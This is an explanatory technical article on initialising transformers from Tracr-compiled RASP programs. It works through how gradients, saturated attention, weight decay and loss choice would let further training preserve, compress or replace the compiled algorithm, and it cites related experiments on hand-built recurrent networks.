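# Initialising transformers from compiled programs and tracking how their mechanisms change under further training

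## Compiled transformers and the question of training them further

A compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights come from a compiler instead of from training. A person writes a short program, and the compiler translates its steps into matrices of numbers that form a network that runs the program. The result is a small network of the same family as large language models, but unusually, people know how it computes its answers before they run it. Researchers built such networks mainly to test the tools of interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Compiled initialisation uses them as the starting point for training, which normally begins from random weights. The initial weights already carry out a program, and training can then change all of them.

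### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Its embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. From there on, each position has one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. If x is its value before some component of the network, its value afterwards is

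x + f(x · W_in) · W_out

where the matrix W_in picks out what the component reads, f is the component's own calculation, and W_out fixes which directions of the stream receive the result.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted average of vectors from those positions to the vector at the receiving position. A feed-forward layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. These steps are enough to build a lookup table or approximate a numerical function.

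Training adjusts all these matrices by gradient descent. This algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A circuit is the set of weights and activations (the values the network computes on a given input) that together carry out a computation. *TuCo* (2025) similarly defines circuits as subgraphs of the network responsible for specific tasks. Isolating a circuit in an ordinary trained network takes a lot of work. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, point out that this is partly because different attention heads may write to the same directions of the residual stream, which makes it hard to follow information from one component to the next.

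### From a program to a network with a known algorithm

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2, ...), and builds new sequences of the same length. An elementwise map changes each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. The select operation applies a yes-or-no condition to every pair of positions and produces a selector, a table of which positions attend to which, which corresponds to an attention pattern. For each position, the aggregate operation then averages the values at the positions the selector picked, as an attention head does with its attention pattern.

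Three lines are enough to count the letter "a":

```
is_a   = (tokens == "a")
prevs  = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_a = aggregate(prevs, is_a)
```

On the input "banana", the first line gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The second makes each position attend to itself and to everything before it. The third averages those values over the positions each one attends to, giving 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2. The count is therefore expressed as the fraction of letters so far that are "a". At the last position this is half of six letters, or three.

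The language excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. For instance, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, and a selector evaluates each pair of positions independently of the others. Within those limits, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for computing histograms, sorting and recognising balanced brackets, and derived from each program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it.

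*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. The paper's main example is the program above with "x" in place of "a". In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer computes the indicator, a later attention head averages it, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream.

Tracr was meant to give interpretability research a ground truth. Researchers can check a method's explanation of a Tracr model against the source code, whereas they have no known right answer for an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model, and they treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, since these models are simpler and tidier than trained ones. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists architectural features of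 current language models that violate Tracr's assumptions, including normalisation of the residual stream and feed-forward layers without bias terms.

### Three things that can happen to the program

Training all the letter counter's weights, on the same task or a related one, may change the program they implement. Mechanism drift is a change during training in how a model computes its output, whether or not the output itself changes. It can be slight or total, and three terms cover the range.

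| Outcome | What stays the same | What changes | In the letter counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The algorithm and its place in the network | Individual weights, by amounts that do not alter the steps | The same head still averages `is_a`, read from the same dimension |
| Compressed | The algorithm | The space it occupies: fewer dimensions, or shared ones | A head still averages `is_a`, which now overlaps with the embedding of "a" |
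| Replaced | At most the outputs | The algorithm | No part of the network averages `is_a`; it may have memorised answers for the training strings |

*TuCo* describes fine-tuning, in an idealised setting, as adding new circuits to those a model already had. Under that description, a compiled program could survive further training intact while the network's output changed.

Accuracy cannot distinguish these outcomes, because different algorithms can give the same answers on every input in a test set. Lindner and colleagues found an example of this in a program that sorts numbers by computing a target position for each token and then moving the token there. They compressed the compiled model into a smaller residual stream by training one projection matrix and freezing all the other weights. The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine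 similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original stored the target position as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model apparently stored it as a single number.

Whether this is still the same program depends on what "the program" includes. The algorithm survived at the level of steps (find the target, move the token), so "compressed" fits at that level. Lindner and colleagues take a stricter view, on which the compiler's labels no longer give the exact ground truth and the model may not be faithful to its source code. The change did not show up in the accuracy figure. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the program has barely changed. For example, a small change to the last step of a letter counter would make its answers wrong even if it still counted correctly.

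The sorting result is evidence only by analogy, because the layers were frozen during training. Direct evidence requires training the compiled weights themselves, which few published experiments do.

### What compiled initialisation is not

Several better-known methods also combine compiled programs with trained networks, and their results do not carry over automatically.

One approach is to keep the compiled weights fixed. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attached compiled networks to a language model as rule modules, so that each output token comes either from the language model or from one of the modules. In their illustration, the language model alone may answer 148843 to 364425 − 216582, and the subtraction module corrects this to 147843. *A CPU Inside an LLM* uses no gradients and writes circuits directly into the weights of a pretrained language model.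 These designs are attractive because a program that receives no gradient updates cannot drift, but for the same reason they provide almost no evidence of how training would change it.

Distillation uses the compiled model as a target for another network. In an early version, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on both the outputs and the attention patterns of a RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the program's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more recent variant, covering 86 RASP programs, that trains a network so that interventions on its internal values have the same effects as interventions on the compiled model.

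Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, distilled three compiled programs into the existing language model GPT-2-large. They trained it to solve each task, to stay close to its old behaviour on ordinary text, and to encode the compiled model's residual stream in a linear subspace of its own residual stream. They trained a baseline in the same way but without the last requirement. When checking that several kinds of bracket each balance, the injected model scored 99.9% and the baseline 100%. On inputs three times as long, the injected model scored 98.5% and the baseline 88.6%, so their mechanisms differed despite their near-equal accuracy on the shorter inputs.

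The results for the other two programs, addition and counting, are a reason not to read too much into that. The injected model did poorly on most of the unfamiliar inputs, often worse than the baseline. The compiled programs themselves could not handle some of those inputs, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably stops representing the program's variables on inputs far from its training data. The experiment also reverses the order of compiled initialisation, because GPT-2 started with its own mechanisms and acquired the program's variables during training.

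Friedman and colleagues reversed the compiler's direction with Transformer Programs, which are transformers trained on data under constraints strict enough that a fixed procedure can convert the finished network into readable Python code. In the basic design, each attention head reads one variable as query, one as key and one as value. A learned table pairs each query value with a single key value, and each position attends to just one other. The head writes its result to dimensions that no other component uses. Gradient descent cannot choose among discrete options directly, so they trained a probability distribution over the options, sharpened it during training, and kept the most probable ones at the end. The resulting models performed reasonably well compared with standard transformers of similar size on tasks that included sorting and named entity recognition, and the extracted code computes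 the same function as the network.

That guarantee holds because the constraints hold throughout training, and compiled initialisation imposes no such constraints. A Tracr model can initially be translated back into its program, but ordinary gradient descent may not preserve this property, and Friedman and colleagues note that there is no clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program. Someone who trains a compiled model without constraints therefore cannot decompile the result to see how it changed, and has to form a hypothesis about the mechanism and test it.

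### Where the idea came from, and why people want it

The practice of initialising a network from a written solution predates transformers. Researchers in the 1990s put symbolic rules into small networks and then trained them. *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation* (2025) credits later work on "adaptive" neural compilation with the general method of initialising a network with a compiled solution and then training it further.

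For transformers, the plainest statement of the idea is in a comment on the forum LessWrong by the user MadHatter, who had independently begun setting transformer weights by hand before RASP was published. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, MadHatter's post explaining the method, reports crude English-to-French translation on about 150 sentences and a classifier for grammatical sentences, both built without gradient descent. A reader asked whether the approach could incorporate learning from data and stay interpretable. MadHatter replied with a list of untried ideas, the first of which was to add random noise to the hard-coded weights and then train them in the usual way. MadHatter wrote that this "Doesn't really help with interpretability or alignment", but might help performance.

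MadHatter gave no reason for the doubt. One plausible reason is that hard-coded weights help interpretability because a person assigned each of them a meaning, and those meanings may no longer hold after free training. A commenter on MadHatter's earlier post, *Teaser*, had hand-coded a network that always chose the best move in a gridworld, a simple game of moving around a grid. The commenter found that the algorithm gradient descent later learned was very different. The hand-coded network gave the available moves nearly equal values, but training pushed the values apart because a wider gap lowered the loss even when the choice of move stayed the same. This is one person's recollection, and nothing in it suggests that training started from the hand-coded weights, so it is at best an analogy. It does show how a change can lower the loss without being needed for the task.

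Compiled initialisation looks more promising as a way to study training than as a way to get an interpretable model. An ordinary network starts from random weights and ends with an unknown mechanism, so a researcher has to reconstruct the mechanism before asking how it changed, and the reconstruction may be wrong. In a compiled model, the starting mechanism is known. Lindner and colleagues list studying how learning affects circuits among the uses of compiled models. In their own compression experiment, they trained only a single shared projection matrix for simplicity, but they mention that one could train other weights too. They say this extra freedom might make the model more realistic but would do less to enforce the known computation. Weaker enforcement is useful for studying how a mechanism changes, because it leaves the mechanism free to change.

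The other motive is to control which algorithm a network ends up with. Some programs are short in RASP but hard for a transformer to learn from data. Vergara-Browne and Soto give the example of recognising balanced brackets. If the initial weights already implement such a program, gradient descent only has to preserve or improve it. How often it does so may depend on the program, which Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest as one explanation for their uneven results. They point to RASP-L, a subset of RASP meant to contain the operations that transformers learn easily.

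## How a compiled program sits in the weights and which weights gradients can move

Tracr writes a program into a few large weights and leaves almost every other weight at zero. This layout makes the program easy to read and determines which changes gradient descent can make first. Lindner and colleagues document the layout directly, but the gradient figures below are calculated from it rather than measured in training runs, except where the text names an experiment.

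### From two lines of code to a plan for the network

The letter counter in the previous section returned a fraction. A variant returns the count itself:

```
picks_a = select(tokens, tokens, key == "a")
count   = selector_width(picks_a)
```

The condition depends only on the letter in the attended position, so every position selects all the a's in the string. The `selector_width` operation counts how many positions a selector picks, so on "banana" it outputs 3 at every position.

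Tracr compiles this in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph, whose nodes here are the tokens, the selector and the count. It then lists the values each node can take, which is possible because the alphabet and the maximum length are known in advance. If the alphabet is a, b and n, and strings have at most six letters, the tokens have three possible values and the count has seven, from 0 to 6. The lists can include values that never occur, and Tracr builds units for those too.

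In the third step, Tracr translates each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, except `selector_width`, which needs a head followed by a feed-forward block. The fourth step assigns these blocks to layers by their longest path from the input. Attention and feed-forward blocks alternate, starting with attention, so the count program fits into one pair. The fraction program needs two pairs, because a feed-forward block must compute `is_a` before a head can average it. That program's first attention block and last feed-forward block do nothing.

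The fifth step gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and the sixth turns the plan into weight matrices. For the count program, the stream has 14 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Number | Contents at the "b" of "banana" | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token: a, b, n, beginning-of-sequence, padding | 5 | 1 for b, 0 for the rest | Embedding |
| Position: 0 to 5 | 6 | 1 for position 0, 0 for the rest | Embedding |
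| Constant | 1 | 1 | Embedding |
| Head output | 1 | 1/4 | Attention head |
| Count | 1 | 3 | Feed-forward block |

Tokens and positions use one-hot codes. The count here is numerical, so the magnitude along a single dimension represents its value. By default, Tracr would use a one-hot code for the count, which would take seven dimensions.

### The selector as a matrix of scores

Each attention head has a query-key matrix that assigns a score to every pair of directions, one from the receiving position and one from the attended position. For this program, the entries that matter are:

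| Receiving position has | a | b | n | Beginning-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any letter | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the constant 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Because the codes are one-hot, a score is a sum of entries from this table. Each "a" scores 100, and each "b" or "n" scores 0. Tracr multiplies a matrix of zeros and ones by 100, its default sharpness, so that the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, comes very close to a yes-or-no choice.

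Tracr requires a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at the start of every input. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head needs a token to attend to even when its selector picks nothing, and BOS fills that role. In ordinary averaging heads, BOS scores 50, halfway between the scores for excluded and selected tokens. Lindner and colleagues explained in a forum discussion of Tracr that the head therefore attends to BOS only if no other token is selected.

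A counting head gives BOS the full 100, so it always shares the attention equally with the selected letters. The head copies a 1 from BOS and a 0 from everywhere else. If the string contains n a's, its output is therefore

x = 1/(n + 1)

For "banana", four positions share the attention, and x is 1/4.

The feed-forward block converts this share, x, back into a count, n = 1/x − 1. It uses a stepped lookup table instead of calculating the reciprocal, because x can take only the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7. The thresholds lie midway between neighbouring values, at about 0.155, 0.183, 0.225, 0.292, 0.417 and 0.75. The block starts from 6 and subtracts 1 for every threshold below x. When x is 0.25, three thresholds lie below it, so the result is 3.

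Each step is the difference between two hidden units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so

ReLU(L(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(L(x − t))

is 0 when x is well below the threshold t and 1 when x is at or above it. The constant L sets the steepness and is 100 by default. Finally, the block erases what the head wrote at the BOS position, because later components expect to find only the BOS code there.

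*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to programming algorithms into transformer weights, describes such constructions as a way to see what problems transformers can solve and what mechanisms they might use. Whether gradient descent can alter a construction is a separate question that depends on derivatives.

### What the softmax lets through

If s_j is the score of position j and p_j its attention weight, the derivative of the softmax is

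∂p_i/∂s_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same position and 0 otherwise. Every derivative with respect to s_j contains p_j as a factor, so a position with almost no attention has almost no gradient. In the counting head, x is simply the attention weight on BOS. For "banana", this gives:

| Attended position | Score | Attention weight | Change in x per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
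| BOS | 100 | 1/4 | +3/16 |
| Each "a" | 100 | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| The "b" and each "n" | 0 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | −2.3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

This attention is saturated, meaning the scores differ so much that excluded positions get almost no weight and almost no gradient. The weight on an "n" is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight on an "a". The "n" weight is therefore smaller than the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and some processors round such numbers to zero.

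Suppose the new training task is to count the a's and n's together. The correct answer for "banana" is now 5, but the compiled model still outputs 3. With a squared-error loss of ½(output − 5)², the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −2.

First imagine that the feed-forward block did calculate 1/x − 1 exactly. Its slope at x = 1/4 would be −16, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the scores would be +6 for BOS, −2 for each "a" and about −7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for each "n". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it would lower the BOS score, raise the scores of the a's and leave the n's alone. Writing the output in terms of the scores shows the effect:

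output = (number of a's) × exp(s_a − s_BOS) + (number of n's) × exp(s_n − s_BOS)

The easy way to raise the output from 3 to 5 is to increase the first exponential from 1 to 5/3, so that each "a" counts as 5/3 of a letter. That gives the right answer for "banana" but the wrong one for "aaa". The correct solution requires the second exponential to rise from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, but the gradient in that direction is practically zero.

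Optimisers such as Adam do not help much. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which normally lets weights with small gradients move about as fast as the others. But it also adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient of 10⁻⁴⁴ is negligible next to that constant, so the weight barely moves. Changing the embedding of "n" does not help either, because the new embedding could attract attention only through the same saturated score.

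### What the lookup table lets through

The actual feed-forward block computes a staircase function, and x = 1/4 lies on a flat part of it. The two hidden units for each threshold below x are both active, but their slopes of +100 and −100 cancel, and the units for thresholds above x are off. This makes the block's slope at x exactly zero, whereas the true reciprocal has a slope of −16 there. So on the first training step, the counting head's query, key and value matrices receive no gradient, even for the selected letters.

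Gradients can still move some weights. One is an entry in the head's output matrix, initially zero, that would copy the head's output into the count dimension, bypassing the lookup. Its gradient is −2 × 1/4 = −1/2. The weights into and out of the active hidden units also have nonzero gradients. Changing any of these weights cannot give the model the number of n's, because almost nothing from the n positions reaches the head's output.

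After the first update, the two units of each step in the staircase no longer cancel exactly. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and a loss on the last letter alone, the slope at x = 1/4 becomes about +8, which is the wrong sign because x should fall as the count rises. The second update therefore pushes the head towards more attention on BOS, which the staircase converts to a lower count of a's. These figures are for a single string and a simple optimiser, but they show that a compiled model's first gradients can point away from a sensible revision of its program.

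### The same revision in a different program

The fraction program responds very differently to the same change of task. Its head attends to every letter so far and averages their `is_a` values, which distinguish "a" (1) from "n" (0). At the last letter of "banana", each of the six letters has an attention weight of about 1/6.

The correct fraction of a's and n's is 5/6, but the model outputs 1/2, so the derivative of the squared-error loss is −1/3. The embedding matrix entry that would let "n" write directly into the `is_a` dimension is zero in the compiled model, but its gradient is −1/3 × (1/6 + 1/6) = −1/9. Raising this entry to 1 solves the new task exactly. The corresponding entries for "a" and "b" also have gradients on this string, so training would need varied examples to settle on changing only the "n" entry.

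Both programs count the a's correctly, but they differ in how easily they learn to include a new letter. Gradients can hardly change an exclusion stored in the attention scores, but they can immediately change one stored in the values that a head averages. Someone choosing a program for compiled initialisation could use this difference to decide which parts further training can easily change.

The sharpness of 100 also makes the balance among selected positions fragile. If training raises the constant dimension at the receiving position from 1 to 1.01, the BOS score rises by 1, x rises from 0.25 to about 0.48, and the model outputs 1 where the answer is 3. Even a shift of 0.2 in the score is enough to move x off the flat part of the staircase around 3.

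Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem with combining selectors. If a program joins two conditions with "or", adding their matrices gives a score of 100 to positions that meet only one condition and 200 to positions that meet both. The softmax then gives almost no weight to the first group, although both groups should get equal weight. This is partly why Tracr does not accept such combinations directly.

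### Units and matrices that receive no gradient

A ReLU unit has zero slope when its input is negative, so the weights leading into it get no gradient on that example. The weights leading out of it get none either, because its output is zero. On "banana", six of the twelve units that form the lookup's steps are off. Most of them are active on other strings, but a unit that is off for all the training data is dead, meaning that gradients cannot turn it back on unless something earlier in the network changes first. For example, if every training string contains an "a", x never rises above 1/2 at a letter position, so the two units for the threshold at 0.75 receive no gradient from those positions.

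Lookups with two categorical inputs have many more such units. Tracr gives each pair of values its own hidden unit, which computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are each 1 if their value is present and 0 otherwise, so the unit is active only when both values are present. A lookup over pairs from a 26-letter alphabet needs 676 units, of which exactly one is active at each position. If a pair never occurs in the training data, training leaves its entry unchanged, apart from any weight decay (a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step).

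If a component computes zAB from an input z, the gradient for A contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. If A and B are both zero, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent can never move either matrix. This applies to a head's value and output matrices and, separately, to its query and key matrices. The simplest way to make a block do nothing is to set all its matrices to zero. If the idle blocks in the fraction program are built this way, gradient descent cannot use them as spare capacity.

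If the first matrix, A, is random and the second, B, is zero, both can still train. B gets a gradient on the first step, and A gets one once B has moved. The order matters for ReLU units because zero input weights give the unit an input of exactly zero. Most software sets the ReLU's slope to zero there, so the unit's weights never train.

### How a compiled model differs from an ordinary one

| | Compiled letter counter | Ordinary transformer before training |
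|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 14; one more for each added letter or position | Set by the designer; 768 for about 50,000 tokens in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Depth | One attention and one feed-forward block, fixed by the program | Set by the designer; 12 of each in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Layer normalisation | None | Usually around every block |
| Weights | Mostly 0, with some 1s and a few near 100 | Small random numbers, often a few hundredths |
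| Attention scores | 0 or 100 | Close together, so no position starts out excluded |
| Unused capacity | Little, or blocked by paired zeros | Nearly all of it open to gradients |

The compiled model is wide because each variable has its own dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that do not use it. With this layout, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need at least 50,000 dimensions. Ordinary models use far fewer dimensions because their features overlap.

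Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding it to a compiled model breaks the program. At a letter position in the count model, three of the 14 entries are 1 and the rest are 0 before the head reads them. Normalisation would turn each 1 into about 1.9 and each 0 into about −0.5. The BOS score would then exceed every other score by hundreds, and the model would output a count of 0 for every string. Anyone who wants normalisation for stable training has to rebuild the program to account for it.

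Ordinary transformers are designed to avoid saturation, while Tracr causes it on purpose. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k, the number of entries in each vector. With 64 entries, scores typically differ from zero by about 8. *Attention Variants*, a chapter from a university course, explains the standard division by √d_k as a fix for this problem, since it brings the typical size of a score back to about 1.

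*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compiles programs written in its own language, PSL, into a transformer with discrete attention. If attention jumps from one position to another with nothing in between, a small change in the scores usually has no effect, so even the scores of the selected positions have no gradient. Training those scores in the usual way would require a different attention function.

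### Making a compiled model trainable

Gradients can pass through frozen compiled layers to train other weights. In the compression experiment by Lindner and colleagues, 300,000 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, trained the projection matrix to work with the frozen layers, even for a sorting program that contains a `selector_width` step. However, the loss also compared every layer's output with that of the same layer in the original model, which gave the matrix a direct training signal at each layer. The experiment does not show that a loss on the final answer alone would have been enough, or that training would have usefully changed the compiled weights themselves.

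Four changes could make those weights easier to train. The effects described below for the first three follow only from the arithmetic, but the fourth has a corresponding experiment.

Adding random noise, an untried suggestion from MadHatter, makes pairs of zero matrices nonzero, so idle blocks start to receive gradients. It does almost nothing for saturated attention, because a score of 0.02 competing with a score of 100 still gets almost no attention weight, just as a score of 0 would. Noise can also break the program. In the example with the constant dimension, an error of 0.01 in the wrong place changed the answer from 3 to 1. Noise in the embeddings would have to be much smaller than is usual for random initial weights, or be added after reducing the sharpness.

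**Softer attention.** Lowering the sharpness restores gradients for excluded letters, at some cost to exactness:

| Sharpness | x for "banana" (exact: 0.25) | Count | Change in x per unit of an excluded letter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2500 | 3 | −2.3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 10 | 0.2500 | 3 | −2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.2487 | 3 | −4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 0.1959 | 4 | −0.014 |

The staircase removes small errors in x, so the count stays exact at a sharpness of 5. At a sharpness of 10, the derivative for an excluded letter is still about 22,000 times smaller than for an "a", but it is well above Adam's constant of 10⁻⁸. Adam could therefore move the excluded score at close to normal speed if the rest of the network passes a gradient back to the head. A lower sharpness also makes the program more robust to errors in the embeddings because it amplifies them less.

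The error from softening attention depends on the length of the string and the type of head. Each excluded letter receives a little attention, and at a sharpness of 5, about 66 of them make the model miscount three a's. Averaging heads tolerate less softening than counting heads because their attention score for BOS is halfway between the scores for excluded and selected positions. At a sharpness of 5, the fraction program gives 0.493 instead of 0.5 for the last letter of "banana", and it has no later staircase function to round the error away.

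Softer attention does not help the counting head at first if the lookup table still has a slope of zero. Reducing the steepness L from 100 to 10 widens the table's steps until they overlap. The slope at x = 1/4 becomes −10, which has the right sign and is not far from the exact reciprocal's −16. But the output for "banana" falls to about 2.4, so the model starts training with a wrong answer on a string it used to get right. Training could correct this, but the change in the weights would then partly reflect that repair, which makes it harder to study how training alters an intact program.

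**Spare heads and neurons.** The safest option is to add new heads and hidden units with random input weights and zero output weights. They contribute nothing at first, so the program stays exact, but their output weights get gradients from the first step. The closest experiment embeds an existing network in a larger one whose added parts start with zero output (see the section on compiling part of a model).

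Spare parts also affect what training is likely to do to the program. On the task of counting a's and n's, a new head with small random scores spreads its attention over all positions, so it immediately attends to the n's that the compiled head excludes. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by training the new head to add the number of n's to the output, while the compiled head stays saturated. Training is therefore likely to keep the compiled circuit and add to it. The later section on fine-tuning compares this expectation with results from a counting model.

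## Why a correct program may not be a resting point for training

Gradient descent stops changing the weights only where the gradient is zero. A program that gives every right answer may not be at such a point, so training can change it even on the task it was written for. The loss may still fall if the outputs grow, a regulariser (an added penalty, usually on large weights) may shrink the weights, and noise may move them without affecting the answers. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments cited here trained a compiled transformer. It consists of arithmetic on compiled weights, theory, and experiments on recurrent networks and ordinary transformers.

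### Right answers with a positive loss

Suppose the letter counter stores its count in a one-hot code. It then has seven output scores, or logits, one for each count from 0 to 6. The right count gets a logit of 1 and the others get 0, so picking the largest logit always gives the right answer.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among options, converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax and takes the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Here that probability is e/(e + 6), or about 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. A model that gave all seven counts equal probability would have a loss of 1.95, so by this measure the perfect counter is not much better than guessing.

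If the right logit exceeds the others by a margin m, then

loss = ln(1 + 6e⁻ᵐ)

This is positive for every finite m and always falls as m rises. Suppose a single weight multiplies all the logits, so that m equals that weight, and plain gradient descent trains it with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Margin | Probability of the right count | Loss | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0 |
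| 5 | 0.96 | 0.040 | about 280 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.00027 | about 37,000 |
| 15 | 0.999998 | 0.0000018 | about 5.4 million |

The weight never stops growing, but its growth soon becomes very slow. Adam removes much of this slowdown, but the effect weakens at a margin of about 20, where the gradient is close to the small constant in Adam's divisor.

Training can make the right answers more probable by multiplying every logit by the same number, which does not alter the program. But it also changes any other weight that makes the right answers more probable, including weights that have nothing to do with counting. For example, about 33% of random six-letter strings of a, b and n contain exactly two a's, but the compiled model gives the answer "2" an average probability of only 18% on such strings. At the last letter, the weight from the dimension for position 5 to the logit for "2" therefore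 has a gradient of about −0.15. Training raises this weight from zero, and the model begins to use the string's length to predict the count, even though it already counts correctly.

These gradients shrink as the margin grows, so a simple precaution is to multiply the compiled logits by 10 before training. This leaves the answers unchanged and lowers the initial loss from 1.17 to 0.0003. If the output is a number, squared error avoids the problem altogether, since an output of exactly 3 for "banana" has zero loss and zero gradient.

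### Weight decay and large weights

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay in AdamW removes 0.01% of each weight per step. A weight of 100 therefore loses a hundred times as much as a weight of 1.

Compiled attention depends on such large weights. A head's scores come from multiplying its query and key matrices, so if both shrink, the scores shrink twice as fast. At these settings, a score of 100 would fall to 5 in about 15,000 steps. Saturated attention passes almost no gradient, so the loss does not slow the early part of this fall. In the count program, the lookup table also rounds away small errors, which delays any correction further. The gradient starts to counteract the shrinkage only when excluded letters begin to affect the answer.

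Weight decay alone can undo saturation. It shrinks the scores, so after thousands of steps gradients can change an exclusion that they could not change at the first step. A compiled selector could therefore survive a short training run intact but change in a longer run with the same settings.

Decay also stops the logits from growing forever. If the penalty on the single output weight w is 0.005w², the weight settles at about 4.8, where the cross-entropy is still 0.05. Training with both cross-entropy and decay therefore has a resting point, but the compiled weights are not there. To reach it, the output weight has to grow from 1 and the attention weights have to shrink from 100.

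### Hand-built recurrent networks

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested whether common training objectives favour a correct network over an incorrect one. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory vector forward. Because an LSTM is not a transformer, the result applies to compiled transformers only by analogy.

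The task was to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Lan and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that one memory value held the number of a's minus the number of b's. Like Tracr, they used large weights (127) to push the network's internal gates almost fully open or shut. The hand-built network gives the right probabilities for strings of any length.

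For comparison, they trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the regulariser, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), early stopping and other settings. The longest training string had 21 a's. The best trained network handled strings with up to 72 a's and failed at 73. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

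Lan and colleagues then computed the training loss at many points around each network. The table gives the lowest values they found, with a coefficient of 0.1 for the L1 and L2 penalties:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 (sum of squared weights) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
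| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

A single weight of 127 adds about 1,613 to the L2 objective, which explains the large gap in that row. Even with cross-entropy alone, the correct network does not minimise the training loss. The hand-built network outputs the true probabilities of the process that generated the strings, but the frequencies in any finite sample differ slightly from those probabilities, so a network can lower its training loss by fitting the differences. One network that Lan and colleagues trained without early stopping reached a training loss of 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65%.

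The correct, hand-built network was at the minimum for only one objective, minimum description length (MDL). MDL adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using it. Lan and colleagues wrote each weight as a fraction, so a large but simple value such as 127 takes fewer bits than a small value with many digits. The hand-built network's advantage came mostly from its simpler weights.

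The check covered only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights around each network, so a wrong network that scores better could exist elsewhere. MDL also changes in jumps as the weights change, so ordinary gradient descent can't optimise it.

That experiment measured losses near the correct network but did not train it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did the training, again with recurrent networks. They started from correct weights and ran Adam for 1,000 epochs on three languages. The figures are percentages by which the test loss exceeded its theoretical optimum:

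| Language | Before training | No regulariser | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Abudy and colleagues conclude that all three objectives push networks away from correct solutions. Without a regulariser, however, the effect is tiny. The L1 and L2 penalties also had a coefficient of 1, ten times the value in Lan and colleagues' table.

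The test loss is a poor measure of whether the counting mechanism survived. It weights strings by how often they occur, and strings with more than 50 a's have a combined probability of about 2 in 100 million, so a network could lose the ability to count past 50 with almost no effect on the loss. The encoded length of the weights rose sharply, from 274 to 5,524 bits in the first language without a regulariser. This increase shows that the weights moved, but not that the algorithm changed, because even a minute change to a weight can turn a simple fraction into a long one.

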